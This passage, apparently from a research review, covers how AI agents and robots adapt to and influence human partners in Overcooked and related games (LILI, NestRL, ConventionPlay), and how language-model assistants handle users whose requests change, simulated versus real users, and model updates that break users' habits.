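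Xie and colleagues also trained a robot arm to block shots at air hockey against another arm, which always aimed away from the last block. LILI blocked 91 per cent of the last 100 shots, compared with 44 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. The blocker earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left, and it steered the striker into shooting there 41 per cent of the time. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so it could have shot left at most half the time.

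In a pilot study, the full LILI agent was too brittle to play against people. It had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, and it failed more often when people's shots were imperfect. The researchers instead reported a test of a version that predicted the opponent's strategy without trying to influence it. Against one expert, this version blocked 29 of 40 shots, while an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked 18. This is evidence that LILI can predict a person's next move, but the person was following the same rule as the robot striker, and the blocker and striker did not share a goal.

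Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that LILI needs live play during training, was trained with scripted partners, and assumes that a partner's behaviour changes only between episodes. Their agents learned from recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings to estimate how much reward each action is likely to lead to, and lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't support.

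This method can find ways to influence a partner that nobody in the recordings used, by joining pieces of different games. In one game, a cook may pick up a plate by mistake and leave it on the counter. In another, a cook may abandon an onion to pick up a plate that happens to be near. Together, these games show that leaving a plate near a partner can get them to serve the soup.

The researchers tested this in two kitchens with altered rewards. In Asymmetric Advantages, soups were worth double if the person delivered them, and in Forced Coordination, soups made only of tomatoes were worth double. The training data were 25 recordings of 1,200 timesteps each, 20 of ordinary play and five in which one player had a secret extra task. Ten people then played with the agents, for 30 games per kitchen and method. The offline agent scored higher than two agents that imitated the recordings and one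 trained with Fictitious Co-Play. In one game it left a plate near the person, who dropped an onion and served the soup. The researchers checked that no recording contained this behaviour.

A second experiment aimed to influence the partner's strategy. One network learned to predict the partner's next action from an eight-number summary of the last four situations, and the agent used that summary to choose its own action. Tomato soups were again worth double. In the recordings, only one player in each pair knew this, which encouraged that player to try to steer the other. In Open Asymmetric Advantages, the trained agent stood between its partner and the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

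With the same ten people, this agent scored higher than both a version of LILI adapted to recorded data and agents without the summary. To check that the higher scores came from the people's responses, the researchers paired every agent with a script that always picked onions. All the agents then scored about the same, so the new agent's advantage with people was not simply due to better cooking.

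The researchers also report that teams earned much more in the last 100 timesteps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because no team can score until it has cooked a soup, so part of the rise would appear even if nobody changed how they played. The blocking example doesn't establish that people gave up onions permanently, because four situations are enough to show which way somebody is walking, but not whether they will go back to onions once the way is clear.

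### People who learn that the robot yields

The table-carrying model assumes that $\alpha$ stays the same, which so far looks reasonable. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the assumption with 43 people who carried the table four times, and they reset the robot's belief after the second. The share of people who adopted the robot's plan was 47 per cent in the first half and 53 per cent in the second, which is not a significant difference. People who had refused in the first half trusted the robot more afterwards (p < 0.001), but only 13 per cent of them changed their minds.

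How readily people adapted in one task only weakly predicted how readily they adapted in another. Another 58 people carried the table with the robot and then met it in a hallway, where each side had to choose left or right. Of those who had refused to adapt with the table, 79 per cent refused again in the hallway, but only half of those who had adapted did so again. Behaviour in one task explained about 12 per cent of the variation in the other.

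People's comments suggest a reason. One person who refused in the hallway wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." This person was reluctant partly because they had seen the robot give way and expected it to do so again. If a robot always yields after two refusals, people learn that two refusals are enough. If it also carried its low estimate of $\alpha$ into the next task, it would yield sooner and confirm their expectation. The researchers suspect that people adapt less as they come to see the robot as more adaptable, but have not tested this.

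Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, measured how influence fades when people keep meeting the same robot. Drivers shared a simulated road with an autonomous car that earned points for slowing them down. The car assumed that a driver would always respond the same way to the same move. Each driver met it 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. By the end, the 45 online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often (p < 0.001), and the ten who drove with a steering wheel got significantly further along the road (p < 0.001). The ten had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so better driving is unlikely to explain the change.

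LILI makes a milder version of the same assumption. It lets the partner's strategy change, but always by the same rule. Sagheb and colleagues let the rule change too. If $z$ is the person's current strategy and $\phi$ describes how that strategy responds to events, their model is

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t),$$

where $s$ is the situation and $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions. In the table example, $z$ would be the way somebody is turning the table and $\phi$ would include their $\alpha$, which could fall each time the robot yields. In tests with 11 people and a drone and 20 drivers, each over more than 25 encounters, robots planning with this model or a simplified form of it kept their influence better than earlier methods did.

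Another remedy comes from *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), which found that robots kept their influence for longer when they deliberately made their actions harder to anticipate. That suits a car trying to slow drivers who want to go faster. In a kitchen with a shared score, it would make the agent harder to work with. Influence may also fade more slowly there, because a cook who earns more by following the agent has no reason to resist it.

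### Knowing which plan is better

The planning robot is useful only if its preferred plan is better. In these studies the researchers ensured this by setting the rewards themselves. In the bottle study, the two bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the "optimal" one was whichever the participant had not chosen. The performance score therefore measured how often the pair followed the robot's plan. Hong and colleagues likewise trained their agent on the altered rewards.

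An agent that may be wrong has less reason to insist. In the earlier example, suppose the robot has the ranking right with probability 0.8, and otherwise its own plan is the one worth 10 points and the person's is worth 11. Winning the person over now gains

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$$

points on average. With an average $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a clash costing 0.3, even the first attempt only breaks even.

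Agents trained in Overcooked can easily rank plans wrongly. For example, the proxy-trained agent that Paleja and colleagues studied mostly stood still when a person tried the more efficient plan of passing items over the counter. If that agent had planned around $\alpha$, how readily a person adapts, it would have steered the most adaptable people away from the better plan.

Letting people see the evidence can reduce this danger. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which people learn from the outcomes of the robot's actions instead of copying its mode, and the robot may fail on purpose to show what it cannot do. A person who has watched the robot fail to lift a bottle can judge for themselves whether to change plan.

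The model attributes every refusal to a low $\alpha$, but a person may refuse because they know something the robot doesn't. If people refuse bad plans more often than good ones, each refusal should also lower the robot's confidence that its own plan is better, and the robot should yield sooner than the table of refusals suggests.

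## Training against partners that adapt

The robots that planned around a person's willingness to adapt relied on researchers' rules for how people change their minds. Another approach is to train the agent with programs that adapt, so that it learns how they respond. One way to do this is to train two agents together, but agents that learn together tend to develop signals that outsiders don't understand.

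### How private signals arise

Suppose two cooks must agree on a recipe without talking, and one happens to step left slightly more often before fetching a carrot. The other is also learning, and scores more when it responds to that step by fetching a tomato. Because the step now leads to more reward, the learning algorithm makes it more likely, and the partner comes to rely on it. After enough training, the partner may do nothing until it sees the step, so it would be left waiting if paired with a new cook who walks straight to the carrots.

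In *NestRL*, Biswas and colleagues trained nine agents jointly with their partners, from different random starting points. The agents succeeded in every episode with the partners they had trained with, but in only 18.75 per cent of episodes with new ones. Part of that drop can be explained without private signals between partners, because an agent that always makes carrot salad will fail with one that always makes lettuce salad. But agents from separate runs that had settled on the same recipe also often failed together, so their habits must have differed in some other way.

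### Three levels of player

NestRL avoids this problem by freezing one side while the other learns. Biswas and colleagues developed it in the kitchen where the cooks must agree on one of three recipes. A barrier separates the cooks, and each recipe needs one ingredient from each side. Each cook chops an ingredient and puts it on a shared plate, and the cook on the right delivers the dish. An episode lasts 40 timesteps and succeeds if the team delivers a complete dish. The same two players play five episodes together in each round.

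Training has three stages:

1. The researchers write three scripts, the level-0 players. Each script always makes the same recipe, whatever the other cook does.
2. Reinforcement learning trains level-1 partners to play with all three scripts. A level-1 partner doesn't know which script it has met, so it has to find out by watching. The researchers then freeze these partners.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the level-2 agent with ten of the frozen level-1 partners.

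A level-1 partner still adapts after its network is frozen, because it uses its memory of the game to choose a recipe. It may make lettuce salad with one agent and carrot salad with another. But it cannot learn a new signal, so the agent gains nothing by inventing one. This arrangement follows Loftin and Oliehoek's suggestion that each layer of players adapt only to the layers below it.

The levels also describe how deeply a player reasons about its partner. A level-0 player considers only the kitchen, a level-1 player considers what its partner will do, and a level-2 player considers how its partner is reasoning about it. The trained networks don't reason this way explicitly, and a network's level only indicates which kind of partner it trained with.

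### What the theorem assumes

Biswas and colleagues prove that this kind of training never produces a "signalling convention", which they define as a pair of policies that relies on an arbitrary signal and whose members cannot play well with members of any other successful pair. The proof assumes that the scripts contain no such signals and that partners stay frozen. It also assumes that some policy could do as well as possible with every partner in the pool, and that training finds a policy with the highest possible average score.

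Let $V_j(\pi)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ with partner $j$, and let $V_j^*$ be the best score that any policy could get with that partner. With $k$ partners,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j^*,$$

and the two sides are equal only if $\pi$ does as well as possible with every partner. By assumption, such a policy exists and training finds it. The partners use no private signals, so a policy that depended on one could not have done well with them. The same argument then covers the next level.

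The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumptions. If training always found a policy that worked perfectly with a whole pool of partners, private signals would hardly be a problem. In practice, NestRL's agent succeeded only about 95 per cent of the time even with its training partners. The theorem's definition of a signal is also narrow. If all ten level-1 partners ignored the agent until it picked up an ingredient, the agent could come to depend on that habit, but the habit would not count as a signal.

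The experiments are better evidence. Six kinds of network trained with adaptive partners lost between 5 and 28 percentage points when they switched from familiar partners to new ones, while the jointly trained agents lost 81. But each jointly trained agent had learned with one partner and each of the others with ten, so some of the difference may come from the number of partners rather than from freezing them.

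### The same networks with different training partners

Biswas and colleagues compared NestRL with methods that researchers had designed to adapt to an unfamiliar partner. The most elaborate is PACE, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*. PACE rewards the agent for finding out who its partner is. During training, part of the network guesses which partner from the pool the agent is playing with, and the agent's reward becomes

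$$r = r_{\text{task}} + c \cdot P(\text{actual partner} \mid \text{record of play}),$$

where the weight $c$ shrinks to zero as training continues.

Ma and colleagues tested PACE in a kitchen where a wall hid part of the room and the partner handled only certain ingredients. To learn which ones, the agent had to walk past the wall, which earned no immediate reward. PACE succeeded in 55 per cent of episodes, compared with 17 per cent without the extra reward. When the partner changed after five of ten episodes, the rate fell only to 44 per cent, because the agent detected the change from its rewards, cleared its record and started exploring again. The partners were all scripts with fixed preferences.

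*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduced LIAM, which learns to predict what the partner sees and does from what the agent can see, and assumes that the partner's policy is fixed. A variant called LIAMX keeps its memory from one episode to the next, as does the "Generalist", which has no additional prediction task. The fifth method, LILI, uses the previous episode to represent the partner's strategy.

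Biswas and colleagues trained each network twice, once with the fixed scripts and once with frozen level-1 partners. They then tested both versions with ten new level-1 partners. The table also shows how often the agent committed first, meaning it was the first to pick up an ingredient of the recipe the team went on to plate.

| Network | Success after training with scripts | Committed first | Success after training with adaptive partners | Committed first |
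|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | Not reported | 83% | Not reported |
| Generalist | 53% | 24% | 87% | 92% |
| LIAM | 50% | 46% | 70% | 73% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 23% | 92% | 94% |
| LILI | 44% | 38% | 68% | 76% |
| NestRL's own network | 63% | 45% | 82% | 80% |

Every network did better after training with adaptive partners, and three of the older ones then scored higher than NestRL's own network, though PACE by only one point. The gain therefore comes mainly from the choice of training partners. Paired tests across the ten new partners confirmed the improvement for four of the six networks. Scores are harder to compare between networks, because each was tested with new partners built with its own type of network.

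Training with scripts taught the networks to identify a partner's recipe. This worked about 95 per cent of the time with scripts, but it helps little with a level-1 partner that is still waiting to see what the agent chooses.

Results for the older methods also depend on how researchers implement them. In an earlier report of the same work, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026), Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues measured 90 per cent success for their own agent, 57.5 per cent for the Generalist and zero for LIAM. LIAM reached 50 per cent in the later tests.

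The same approach worked in a second game, in which two players walk around a grid and pick up one of three fruits by standing next to it and loading it at the same moment. Biswas and colleagues found that the NestRL agent succeeded 86 per cent of the time with new adaptive partners, while four agents trained by other methods with fixed players succeeded between 38 and 58 per cent of the time. All five agents succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time with fixed players.

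### Waiting and committing first

The level-1 partners learned to wait. In 85.5 per cent of episodes with a script, they committed to a recipe after the script did, typically five timesteps later. The level-2 agent learned to commit first, and did so in 79.6 per cent of episodes with new partners. When it led, the partner's first ingredient fitted the agent's recipe 84 per cent of the time. Nobody programmed these roles, which resemble the waiting and initiative that van Zoelen and colleagues saw in human-robot teams.

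Among the networks that trained with adaptive partners, those that committed first more often also tended to succeed more often. Within its own games, the NestRL agent succeeded in 88.7 per cent of the episodes in which it committed first and 83.1 per cent of those in which it followed, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). These figures leave out episodes in which nobody put an ingredient on the plate, so they do not measure how many deadlocks the agent prevented by committing first.

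An agent may only need to lead to do well in this kitchen. Level-1 partners also succeeded with the original scripts in about 88 per cent of the episodes where somebody plated an ingredient. A script that always made carrot salad would therefore probably do about as well with these partners as the level-2 agent does, but it would fail with a partner that insisted on another recipe.

A language model also did well without any training in the game. Biswas and colleagues used a program called ProAgent to let GPT-6.1 choose actions such as chopping or delivering. The model succeeded 89 per cent of the time with the adaptive partners, seven percentage points more than NestRL's agent.

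### A partner that cannot follow

Leading is less useful if the partner cannot make the recipe the agent chooses. Biswas and colleagues built a larger kitchen with six recipes in three pairs, where each partner could make only one pair. In this kitchen, NestRL's agent succeeded 77 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1 succeeded 33 per cent of the time, rising from 16 per cent in the first episode of a round to 46 per cent in the fifth. The five older networks succeeded between 28 and 41 per cent of the time, but they had trained only with scripts, so these results do not show how much of the NestRL agent's advantage came from its training partners.

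The NestRL agent learned to probe its partner by picking up an ingredient and holding it while it watched the partner. The partner typically fetched one of its own ingredients within 12 timesteps if the agent's ingredient belonged to a recipe the partner could make, and took 29 if it did not. In 97.5 per cent of the cases where the agent put an ingredient on the plate, it had waited until the partner handled a suitable one.

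Probing rarely led to success in episodes that began badly. After picking up an unsuitable ingredient, the agent switched to a suitable one 61 per cent of the time, and the team succeeded in only 21 per cent of the episodes where it switched. The team never succeeded without a switch, so about one in eight episodes with a bad start ended in success.

The agent did well mainly because its first ingredient was suitable in 87 per cent of episodes, when a random choice would be right one time in three. An agent that guessed in the first episode of a round and remembered the answer for the other four would be right

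$$\frac{1/3 + 4}{5} \approx 87\%$$

of the time. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a probe in one episode pays off mostly in the next.

### Steering towards a better convention

NestRL's recipes are all worth the same, so leading a partner to any of them does no harm. When some conventions are worth more than others, an agent that follows its partner too readily can get stuck with a poor convention. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) address this problem in *ConventionPlay*, comparing it to two strangers who each speak several languages, some better than others, and try a few before settling on one.

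Their method starts with a large set of self-play agents and groups them into conventions by which ones play well together. It then trains level-1 partners that can each follow some but not all of the conventions. The final agent trains with both these partners and the original self-play agents, which never change convention. NestRL's agent trained only with level-1 partners.

The mix of partners affects how long it is worth probing. Suppose 20 rounds remain and the partner is following a convention worth 5 points a round. Joining it earns 100 points. The agent could instead spend three rounds on a convention worth 8, earning nothing while the partner decides. If the partner then switches, the team earns $8 \times 17 = 136$. If it doesn't, the agent gives in and the team earns $5 \times 17 = 85$. Probing is worthwhile if the chance of a switch is above

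$$\frac{100-85}{136-85} \approx 29\%.$$

An agent that trains only with fixed partners learns that the chance is zero, so it never tries.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in three games. In the first, two players try to choose the same action in each of 20 rounds. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks, and in the third, they take turns using tools to build an object. Some test partners were adaptive agents trained by much the same method as the training partners, and others were hand-written adaptive programs. One of these programs played a default action until the agent chose another action it could copy, then played that action for the rest of the game.

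The table covers the versions in which every convention has a different value. Each figure is the team's score as a percentage of the best possible score with that partner. The first number is for the version of ConventionPlay that groups agents by clustering, and the second is for whichever existing method did best.

| Game | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-written adaptive partners |
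|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 86 / 95 | 81 / 64 | 51 / 49 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 97 / 88 | 91 / 75 | 78 / 63 |
| Building an object | 63 / 61 | 67 / 18 | 68 / 29 |

NestRL lacks a test with hand-written partners. Biswas and colleagues trained their new partners by the same method as the old ones, changing only the random starting points. They also selected the two sets so that level-1 partners from one did badly with level-1 partners from the other. But two players that both wait will do badly together however similar they are, so poor results between the sets don't show that the new partners behaved differently towards the agent.

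ConventionPlay kept a large advantage with hand-written partners in two of the three games, but in the matching game its lead shrank from 17 points to 2. Probing also delayed coordination in that game. With a fixed partner that followed the least valuable convention, the ConventionPlay agent took three to six rounds to adopt that convention, while most of the other agents adopted it after one to three.

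In the building game, the existing methods did badly with adaptive partners because each side waited for the other to commit. One of these methods, SyKLRBR, also trains agents in levels but does not limit which conventions its level-1 players can follow. It reached less than 5 per cent of the possible score with the trained adaptive partners, so training in levels does not by itself prevent deadlock.

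### The study with people

Sriraman and colleagues did not test their agent with people. Biswas and colleagues recruited 25 people online to play with NestRL's agent and with PACE, in balanced order. Each person played two rounds of five 40-second episodes with each agent. Teams with the NestRL agent delivered the dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 52.0 per cent for PACE (p = 0.024). The sample is small, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 51 percentage points.

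Success rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL's agent and stayed flat with PACE, and the slopes differed significantly (p = 0.008). People rated the NestRL agent more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 compared with 2.56 for PACE (p = 0.018), and felt less rushed with it. They also rated it more proactive, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.071).

The rise could come from people learning to follow an agent that makes its choice clear early. In simulation, the agent stuck to one recipe in 89 per cent of episodes with partners that could make all three, so its choice would have been easy to recognise. Participants had also practised following in 11 episodes with rule-based partners before the main rounds, and the instructions warned them that the AI might prefer certain recipes. This practice resembles the training that taught level-1 partners to wait and may have favoured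 an agent that leads.

The two agents in the study also differed in more than one way. PACE had trained only with scripts, while the NestRL agent had a different network and had trained with adaptive partners. In simulation, PACE's success rate rose from 56 to 83 per cent, matching NestRL's, when it trained with adaptive partners, but people played with the weaker version. The study shows that people did better with NestRL's agent, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from its training partners. Agents can also get better results with people while still training with fixed partners. Ahmad and colleagues, whose agent chooses among learned skills, report scores with people 22 to 47 per cent higher than those of HiPT, another agent that trains with fixed partners.

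### People who do not wait

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt by processes other than reasoning in levels, and sometimes irrationally. This matters less if people behave like level-1 partners for some other reason. For example, an agent can lead someone who follows it out of politeness as easily as someone who has worked out its goal.

A person who also tries to lead is a bigger problem. NestRL's agent never trained with such a partner, because the method stops at level 2. If both players commit to different recipes at the same time, one has to give way, and the agent has had little practice at that. Some people do try to lead, such as the card player who paused between cards to slow a partner down.

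In an earlier version of *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman and colleagues paired agents with copies of themselves. In a matching game where some actions were worth more than others, two copies of the ConventionPlay agent reached 60 per cent of the possible score, while pairs from three other methods reached between 71 and 92 per cent. In a game where the players had to meet at a landmark, the ConventionPlay pair did slightly better than the others. Two agents that both try to steer can therefore interfere with each other, though not in every game.

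Biswas and colleagues could find out how often this happens by measuring who commits first in the recorded games with the 25 participants, as they have already done for simulated partners. They also have one version of PACE trained with scripted partners and another trained with adaptive ones. Having people play with both would show how much the adaptive training partners contribute.

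## Assistants whose users keep changing

Users of a language-model assistant can tell it what has changed, for example that the budget has gone up or that the guests are now vegan. The cooks in Coordination Ring can't talk, so when one reverses direction, the agent has to work out the change from a few moves.

Other differences make the assistant's job harder. Both cooks know from the start that they want soup, but someone planning a holiday may discover what they want only by reacting to suggestions. The assistant also gets no score when the conversation ends, so it has to judge from what the user writes whether it has helped.

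The Overcooked results therefore apply to assistants only by analogy until researchers measure the same failures in conversation. So far, they have found that some assistants hold on to outdated information and that some simulated users behave unlike people. There is less evidence on how users learn and cope with updates, or on how far an assistant could steer them, and some of it is argument rather than measurement.

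### Requests that arrive in pieces or change

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took tasks that language models already did well and split each into pieces. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per message.

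Average performance across 15 models and six kinds of task was 39 per cent lower when the task came in pieces over several messages than when it was given all at once. Models kept about 95 per cent of their performance when the same pieces came in a single message, so the rewording was not the main cause. The models mostly became less reliable rather than less able. Their best runs on a task got 16 per cent worse, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

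Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with guesses and then relied on their own wrong answers. An Overcooked agent fails in a similar way when it decides early which partner it has met and sticks to that conclusion. In a conversation, however, the misleading evidence includes the model's own replies.

Newer models do better, but they still have trouble when users change their requests. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) wrote conversations in which the user adds details, corrects them or moves on to a related task. Each conversation ends with the request from an existing test, so that test's checker can mark the final answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right.

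| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole task at once | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Adds details later, twice | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Corrects details, twice | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Changes task, twice | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Does all three, twice each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Corrections lowered GPT-5.5's scores only slightly, while a change of task lowered them by 11.5 points in maths and 15 in database queries. The software results cover only 50 tasks, so a difference of four points is two tasks.

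Losing track of the request explains only part of the drop in performance. After each message, the researchers asked an older model, GPT-5.1, what the user currently wanted. It was right 96 per cent of the time after two corrections and 82 per cent after two changes of task. They also restated the full current request in every message. This raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries from 65 to 75 per cent when the user changed task, still below the 80 per cent it reached with a single message. Earlier parts of the conversation therefore interfered even when the latest message contained the full request.

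A user may also suggest a change and then drop it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this with problems such as finding the cost of four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, which is $300. Partway through, the user suggests two bags instead. The answer becomes $150 if the user accepts the change and stays at $300 if they reject it. In another version, the user only asks two questions about the number of bags, without changing it.

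The table gives the percentage of 414 tasks that models got right. The figures for the two individual models are calculated from their scores on each kind of task.

| Conversation | Average of eight models | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 91.7 | 95.4 | 93.0 |
| Details spread over several messages | 55.4 | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| The same, plus two questions from the user | 51.0 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
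| The same, plus a change the user accepts | 49.9 | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, plus a change the user rejects | 47.4 | 58.2 | 53.9 |

Spreading out the details lowered the average by far the most. An accepted change lowered it by another 5.5 points, but two harmless questions lowered it by 4.4, so most of that loss seems to come from the extra conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 did no worse when the user changed their mind. A rejected change was harder for most models. Luna, for example, had to compare the earnings of two people paid $0.80 and $0.50 per task. The user suggested $0.90 for the first person and then withdrew it, but Luna used $0.90 anyway. Across ten models, 60 per cent of the new errors after a rejected change contained the rejected content.

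These scores probably exaggerate how badly the models cope. Five of the eight models, though very different in ability, scored between 42 and 43 per cent on database tasks with spread-out details, which suggests that something in the test limited them all. On problems from the same school maths collection, GPT-5.5 lost only 3 points when Tack and colleagues held back two details, while Luna lost 18 when Chen and colleagues revealed the details one by one. The size of the loss depends on the model and on how finely the test splits the task.

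Models also differ in how well they track repeated changes. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an overwritten price after a series of revisions, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more consistent.

The users in the tests by Tack and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues are switching partners. They follow a script for when to correct a detail or drop a suggestion, whatever the assistant has just written. Real users also change their requests because they notice a problem in a draft that they hadn't thought of. These experiments measure how well models follow a change, but not how they cope with changes caused by their own replies.

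### Simulated users and real ones

Language models often play the user in tests of assistants, just as human proxies stand in for people in Overcooked. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this substitution using 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The same assistant served 451 people and 31 simulated users, all of whom were told which customer to play.

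The assistant completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. Simulated users tended to be more polite than people, give more information at once and push back less when something went wrong. One simulated user, played by GPT-4o, sent short messages 1 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people. In a small trial, a more realistic prompt made the simulated user more like people in some ways but lowered its overall resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

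The automatic score was a poor substitute for the person's judgement too. It marks a task as complete if the company's database ends up in exactly the right state. People judged that 71 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as complete had failed or only partly succeeded. An assistant trained on that score would be maximising a measure that users often disagree with.

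*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from the same collection. The simulated users made the assistant look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

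Simulated users may still be good enough to show which of two assistants is better. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), the earlier SimulatorArena project found that simulated users with profiles of real people ranked assistants much as people did, though only in maths tutoring and document writing. But how well simulated users match real ones can depend on the outcome measured. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated and real shoppers completed tasks at similar rates and in a similar number of messages, but they chose different products and used different strategies. The real shoppers also reported more satisfaction and trust.

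The closest parallel to the first Overcooked study, as far as training goes, is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

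The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one only 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance, although it had earned higher scores with its training partner. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitation of real users 58.1 per cent of the time. A larger imitation model produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing model did not. As in the kitchen, the assistant learned to suit the partner it practised with, and practising with a copy of real behaviour prepared it better for people.

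This result may not hold for every kind of task. Zhou and colleagues found that a simulator trained in much the same way, on real users' messages, resembled people less than several ordinary language models did. Their tasks required the simulator to follow detailed instructions, which the small specialised model did badly. Suh and colleagues tested open conversation, where sounding like a real user may matter more than following instructions.

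*MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user by rewarding it for showing 13 realistic patterns of human behaviour at suitable points in a conversation. Across eight settings, assistants trained with this user did better than assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The test users were nine other models, so the results show that the training carries over to unfamiliar simulators, but not that people would benefit.

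Suh and colleagues' simulated users can react to the assistant, but each keeps the same goal throughout a conversation of at most five exchanges. The argument about frozen partners suggests that training with such users gives an assistant little reason to check whether the goal has changed. To test that, researchers could train two copies of the assistant, adding users who change their goals for only one of them, and compare how well the copies work with people.

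### Whether users get better with practice

Usage data from a working assistant give some idea of how people change over months. Anthropic (2026) examined a week of conversations with its assistant, Claude, from February 2026 in its Economic Index report *Learning curves*. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow type of task, and 4 points after also controlling for the model, the country and the kind of use.

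Experienced users were also more likely to work through a task with Claude in several steps and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction. They used it more for work and asked fewer personal questions. This fits the idea that people learn how to use an assistant, but the data come from different people at one point in time, not from the same people over time.

People who do badly with an assistant may stop using it, which could produce the same gap without any learning. Suppose half of new users succeed 65 per cent of the time and the other half 55 per cent, for an average of 60. If everyone in the second half leaves within six months, the remaining users average 65, which is 5 points better than new users, although nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and also that early users may have been more skilled from the start. It measures success by Claude's own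 assessment of the conversation, which adds uncertainty.

Live experiments in which people repeatedly work with the same language model on a shared task would separate these explanations, but few exist. The closest example in this area is the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, but its players did not share a score. The model may contribute little to any improvement, since in Yang and colleagues' card game most models improved less consistently than people did.

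People may also learn less with a partner they believe to be an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert operated the supposed AI teammate. All-human teams still did better overall (p = 0.0001), though not significantly on easy tasks (p = 0.44), and they gained more from experience. The teammate's skill is unlikely to explain this, since an expert was in control. But this was a control task rather than a conversation, so applying the result to language-model assistants is an inference.

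### When an update breaks a habit

An assistant can also change while its user stays the same, and a more accurate assistant can then make the team less accurate. Suppose a program sorts 80 out of 100 documents correctly, and all 20 mistakes are on handwritten ones. A user who has noticed this checks every handwritten document and corrects the mistakes, so the team gets all 100 right. An update then raises the program's accuracy to 85. It now missorts only five handwritten documents, but it also missorts ten typed ones, which the user has learned not to check. The team's score falls to 90.

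*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) is an early study of this problem. People made 150 decisions with advice from a program. For the first 75, the program was right 80 per cent of the time, and then the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85 per cent of the time. If the new program made mistakes in the same kinds of case as the old one, the team did better. If it made new kinds of mistake, the team did worse than it would have without the update. Performance later levelled off again as people learned the new pattern of mistakes.

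To remedy this, the researchers retrain the program with an extra penalty for getting something wrong that the old version got right. This makes updates more compatible with people's habits, but the program may lose some accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts this trade-off for each user, since a new mistake doesn't harm someone who never meets that kind of case. The gains in its tests varied widely between users.

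Tack and colleagues' results contain a possible example with language models. When the user gave the whole request at once, GPT-5.2 answered 77 per cent of database queries correctly, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-5.1. When the request evolved over several messages, GPT-5.2 scored 61 per cent and GPT-5.1 scored 66 per cent. Updating from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 would have helped people who write complete requests and hurt people who work out what they want as they go. The test had only 100 queries, so chance could explain either difference, and it did not involve real users with established habits.

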